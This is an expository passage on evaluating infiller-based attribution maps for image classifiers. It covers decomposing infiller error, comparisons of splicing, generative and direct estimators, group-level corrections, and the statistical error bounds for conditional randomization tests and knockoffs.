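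The comparison also fails if the replacement depends on what was removed. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring and the tabular version of LIME don't fully remove values, because their replacements still depend on those values. A very light blur would leave the classifier's score almost unchanged and get a nearly perfect result. Masks that trace an object's outline can also leak information, so masks need to be placed independently of the content they cover.

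Using n random fills per gap also adds the variance of the fill scores, divided by n, to the average squared gap. With a single fill, the infiller that restores the object 70% of the time would have an average squared gap of 0.243. One that always restored it would have a larger true error but an average squared gap of only 0.128, because its fills never vary. Using many fills, or estimating the extra variance and subtracting it, prevents this misranking.

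### What the measured gaps reveal

Frye and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the average score when features are missing. Splicing takes the missing values from random data points. The generative method uses a variational autoencoder as the infiller, and the direct method trains a network to predict the average without generating fills. The table gives their average squared gaps. The last column shows the generative infiller's typical error (the square root of its average squared error), calculated using the decomposition.

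| Data | Splicing | Generative | Direct | Typical error of the generative infiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | about 0.10 |
| Abalone measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Census records | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | 0.12 to 0.16 |

For drug use, the irreducible term can be calculated from matching people and is 0.0436. The generative method exceeds it by 0.0100, which gives a typical error of 0.10. The direct method exceeds it by only 0.0005.

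The irreducible term is unknown for the other datasets, but it must be between zero and the direct method's result. For the digits, the generative infiller's average squared error must therefore be between 0.0257 − 0.0121 = 0.0136 and 0.0257. The square roots of these bounds give the range in the table, apart from sampling noise in the test data and in the fills.

These results give good evidence that the generative infiller was better than splicing, but they show that its errors were not negligible. The results are averages over all classes and masks of many sizes, so they don't give the error for a particular region. Shapley values combine many such averages, and the errors may partly cancel or add up. When only one region is removed, an error in the average carries over fully to the attribution.

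The direct method was more accurate on all four datasets and needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations. However, it must be retrained for each classifier, whereas an infiller can be reused for any classifier trained on the same data. The direct method also produces no fills, so when it makes a mistake, nobody can look at a picture and find an error such as a keyboard where there should have been a plate.

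Training on every possible mask is also impractical. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* calculates that 1,000 training examples with 16 features would produce 65,534,000 rows. For images, a direct network has to learn from a sample of masks and generalise to the rest.

### Correcting groups of images

Averaging the attributions without squaring them shows the direction of the error. For a given k, the average of f(x) − v over real completions is μ − v, which is the infiller error. With a perfect infiller, a region's attributions for a fixed class should therefore average zero over held-out images, even though individual attributions can be large.

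A researcher can check this within a group, such as photographs with tram tracks visible below the gap. If the masked region's "tram" attribution averages 0.15 in this group, the infilled images' scores are on average 0.15 too low. The infiller may be leaving out overhead wires that real photographs would contain.

The researcher has to choose the group using only the kept part. If they included only photographs that the classifier recognises as trams, the original scores would be unusually high, and the average attribution could be positive even with a perfect infiller.

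Subtracting 0.15 from every attribution would correct the group's average but might not correct any individual image. For example, half the images might have an error of 0.45 and the other half −0.15. Smaller groups would help separate these two halves, but each group would contain fewer real completions. A network could also learn to predict the error from the kept part of each image but, as with the direct method, its corrections would depend on how well it generalises to new images.

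### When the classifier responds to an unrealistic fill

Some fills contain smears, seams or impossible objects that never occur in real data, so the true probability of these fills is zero. If they make up a share u of all fills and the classifier gives them an average score of s, they contribute −us to the infiller error. The classifier was never trained on such inputs, so s could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

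Suppose an infiller removes the wires above a tram but leaves a faint smear in the sky. The classifier gives the original photograph a score of 0.90 and the smeared version 0.30, but it would give a version with a clean sky 0.50. The wires therefore get an attribution of 0.60 instead of 0.40. The extra 0.20 would disappear if either the infiller left no smear or the smear didn't affect the classifier's score. Both models are needed to produce it, so there is no unique way to divide it between them.

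When the goal is to explain this classifier, the 0.20 counts as infiller error, because the classifier is fixed and the fill should change. Someone trying to improve the classifier might still want to know that it responds to smears.

If a detector mistakes a realistic inpainted boat for a seal, the attribution should reflect that mistake, because the detector would probably make it with a real boat too. In the harbour-seal study, the inpainter produced seal-shaped boats, which made it hard to tell whether the detector's mistakes were of this kind.

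When Frye and colleagues spliced handwritten digits together, the classifier made informative predictions only when most of the original pixels remained. The direct method avoids this problem because it runs the classifier only on real inputs. A large disagreement between the direct network's prediction and the infiller's average is therefore a good reason to inspect the fills, although the direct network may be wrong instead.

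### Error bounds for statistical tests

Statisticians have worked out how errors in an estimated conditional distribution affect some tests. One is the conditional randomization test, which asks whether a feature X provides any information about an outcome Y once the other features Z are known. It works as follows:

1. The researcher estimates the distribution of X given Z, often from additional data without outcomes.
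2. A program replaces every value of X in the dataset with a random draw from that distribution, and repeats this M times.
3. It calculates a statistic, such as the correlation between X and Y, for the real dataset and each copy.
4. The p-value is one plus the number of copies whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, divided by M + 1.

If X adds no information and the estimated distribution is correct, the real dataset is indistinguishable from its copies. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time. In *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) prove that an incorrect distribution can raise this false positive rate by at most the total variation distance:

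$$P(\text{p-value} \le \alpha) \le \alpha + D_n$$

D_n is the distance between the true and estimated distributions for all n observations together, so small errors in each observation accumulate. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, is 0.0001 per observation, then D_n is at most √(0.0001n/2). As n increases from 50 to 5,000, this bound rises from 0.05 to 0.50, and the guaranteed limit on the false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.55.

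Berrett and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly exact in the worst case, when the test uses many copies and the statistic most sensitive to the error. Common statistics such as correlation may be less sensitive. In this worst case, their own test, which reorders the observed values of X instead of generating new ones, is affected no more than the conditional randomization test.

Some assumption about the distribution is unavoidable. Berrett and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous data, no test can limit false positives under every possible distribution and still detect any real effect better than chance.

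The corresponding result for knockoffs concerns the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that add no information beyond the others. The usual knockoff procedure selects features that appear more important than their synthetic copies, and keeps this rate below a chosen level q if the distribution of the features is known. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that with an estimated distribution

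$$\text{FDR} \le q\,e^{\varepsilon} + P\Big(\max_j \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j > \varepsilon\Big)$$

for any ε ≥ 0. The quantity in the brackets measures how easily someone who knew the true distribution could tell an uninformative feature from its knockoff, using the whole dataset. The maximum is taken over all uninformative features.

The required accuracy is high. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and 100 features, and the target false discovery rate is q = 0.10. If the relevant probability ratios are never wrong by more than about 1%, another result in the paper limits the actual rate only to about 0.42. If the ratios are accurate to 0.1%, the limit is about 0.12.

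These figures are for the worst case. Barber and colleagues explain that an error in the distribution matters only if the chosen importance statistic can detect it, much as an infiller's mistake matters only if the classifier responds to it. But they also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no guarantee that covers all methods can be much better. *ARK* (2023) develops further theory for knockoffs based on incorrect distributions, and *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for the Model-X Split Knockoffs variant.

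### Why these bounds do not certify a map

The bounds limit how often a procedure makes mistakes over many possible datasets, not the error in the attribution of one region in one photograph. At a false discovery rate of 10%, about one selected feature in ten is expected to be uninformative, but the rate doesn't identify which ones.

The tests also differ from attribution maps because they check for a relationship between a feature and an outcome across a population, while a map describes how one classifier's score depends on one input. A researcher could use the classifier's score as the outcome. A positive result would then show that a region sometimes affects the score in a way the other regions don't predict, but not that it does so in the photograph being explained.

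Even for populations, the bounds include the distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is unknown for an infiller. According to Berrett and colleagues, this distance becomes small if the true distribution belongs to a known family with k parameters and the researcher estimates it from far more than n × k additional observations, where n is the number of test observations. For 100 test images and a million parameters, that would be far more than 100 million additional images. Nobody knows whether the true distribution of photographs belongs to the family that an inpainter can represent.

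The guarantees apply to complete test procedures, not to every use of their synthetic data. Popescu and colleagues put knockoffs into FIDO's mask search but did not use the knockoff selection procedure, so its limit on false discoveries doesn't apply to their maps. Their knockoffs also depended on the autoencoder that generated them. They tried two sizes for the autoencoder's internal code and rejected the larger because it overfitted, which worsened the balance between changing the original image and keeping it recognisable to the classifier.
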